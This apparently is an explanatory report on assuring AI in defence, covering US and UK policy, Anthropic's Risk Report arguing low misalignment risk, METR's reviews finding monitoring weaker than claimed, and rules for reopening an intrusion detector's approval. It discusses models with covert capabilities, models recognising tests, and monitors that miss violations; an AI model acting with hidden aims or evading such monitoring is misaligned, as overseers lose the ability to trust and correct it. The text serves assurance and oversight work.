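The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the US armed forces and defence agencies. It requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators". It also requires AI in these weapons to follow the department's ethical principles. One of them, "traceable", calls for relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The department could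 meet both requirements without explaining what happens inside a neural network, since an operator can understand a display and an auditor can trace a dataset without that explanation.

The directive covers weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to the intrusion detector. Whether it applies to targeting software is more disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software-linked chain from sensor to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

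The 2023 text may soon be out of date. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update was September 3, so a contractor should confirm which edition applies before basing a case on it.

The British Ministry of Defence's main policy on using AI safely is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also called JSP 936. Part 1, a directive that staff must follow, requires the ministry's AI to align with five principles, including "understanding" and "reliability". *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, a discussion aid rather than a rule, says that developers, operators and decision-makers all need "a sufficient level of comprehension" of a system and its outputs.

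The word "sufficient" leaves a lot to judgement. For the intrusion detector, it could mean that the engineer can name the features behind most alerts, that analysts know which attacks the detector tends to miss, and that the approving manager can state which claims have weak evidence. Writing down such tests in advance would make the principle easier to enforce. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive. Assurance is also a research area of DARPA's AI Forge.

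### METR's review of a real case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains something close to an assurance case for its language models. One section argues that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Claim 1 of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Claim 3 is that severe, undiscovered misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely".

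Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and an assessment of the finished models. Each line alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion in Claim 3 if they are reasonably independent. But if similar tests cleared both the earlier models and the current ones, a blind spot in those tests would weaken two of the four lines. Claim 3 needs strong support because Claim 6 is only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if undiscovered misalignment of this kind exists.

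Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

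Jurkovic and colleagues found two main gaps. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report also led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models, one of its safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The finding about capabilities limits how long the conclusion will hold. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the safety case weakens with each more capable successor, even if the developer changes nothing else. Evidence about a model's internal activity could help compensate for this, but only if auditors can show that their methods detect deliberately planted misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

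Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. After its comments, the reviewers only made minor wording changes, added clarifications and changed some of their methodology. Even so, a reviewer who needs the developer's permission to publish is less independent than a government inspector.

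METR had much more access for a second review, in November, of the risk that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's conclusions were therefore better informed than in October, but harder for others to check.

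A defence agency that buys a language model will face the same problem. Its contract could allow its own cleared staff to inspect the evidence, including the cases where monitoring failed. The agency should also ask for claims specific enough for an auditor to check, such as that a monitor caught 90 of 100 staged violations, rather than that a model is "well aligned". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

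### When to review the decision again

An approval covers one model doing one job under the conditions that the case describes. The Ministry of Defence treats assurance as a repeated cycle rather than a single check, according to a summary of its guidance for suppliers by the law firm Burges Salmon. Four kinds of change should reopen the case for the intrusion detector.

| Change | Example | What to check again |
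|---|---|---|
| Model update | The supplier retrains the network | All six claims, starting with the original acceptance tests |
| New data | The company moves its email to a cloud service, so normal traffic looks different | Detection, false alarms, shortcuts and monitoring |
| Changed mission | Managers want the detector to block traffic automatically | The main claim, the acceptable error rates and the damage a wrong verdict could do |
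| Incident | An intruder gets past the detector | The claim that failed, and every other claim that relied on the same evidence |

The NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one, because it may give quite different results, especially near the limits of what the old model could do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the 2023 version of the US weapons directive similarly requires a weapon to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Explanations need repeating too, since a retrained detector can reach the same accuracy using different features. A supplier can update a model on its own servers without the customer knowing, so the contract should require notice of each update and a version number.

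New data is harder to notice because nobody decides to change anything. The NCSC warns that an organisation can't rely on the model to reveal a jump in its error rate. The company could stage 20 varied attacks every week and reopen the case if the detector misses four or more. A detector that still catches 95% of attacks would miss that many by chance in about 1.6% of weeks, or roughly once every 14 months. If its detection rate had dropped to 70%, the rule would have an 89% chance of revealing the drop in the first week. This works only if the staged attacks keep up with what real intruders do.

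A change of mission can invalidate the case for deploying a model even if its test results stay the same. Fifty false alarms a day may be tolerable when an analyst reads them, but not when each one disconnects an employee. Moving a vehicle detector from counting traffic to proposing targets is a far larger change, and evidence that it counts traffic well should count for little when deciding whether to use it for targeting.

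After an incident, investigators need the exact model that made the decision, its inputs and the settings in force at the time. Without all three, they can't compute a reliable explanation or rerun the decision with one thing changed. The NCSC advises organisations to consider how long they may need to explain or defend actions based on a model's output, and whether that will require the security logs, weights or training data. Before deployment, the company should decide what to keep and for how long, because the supplier may have deleted the old model by the time an investigator asks for it.
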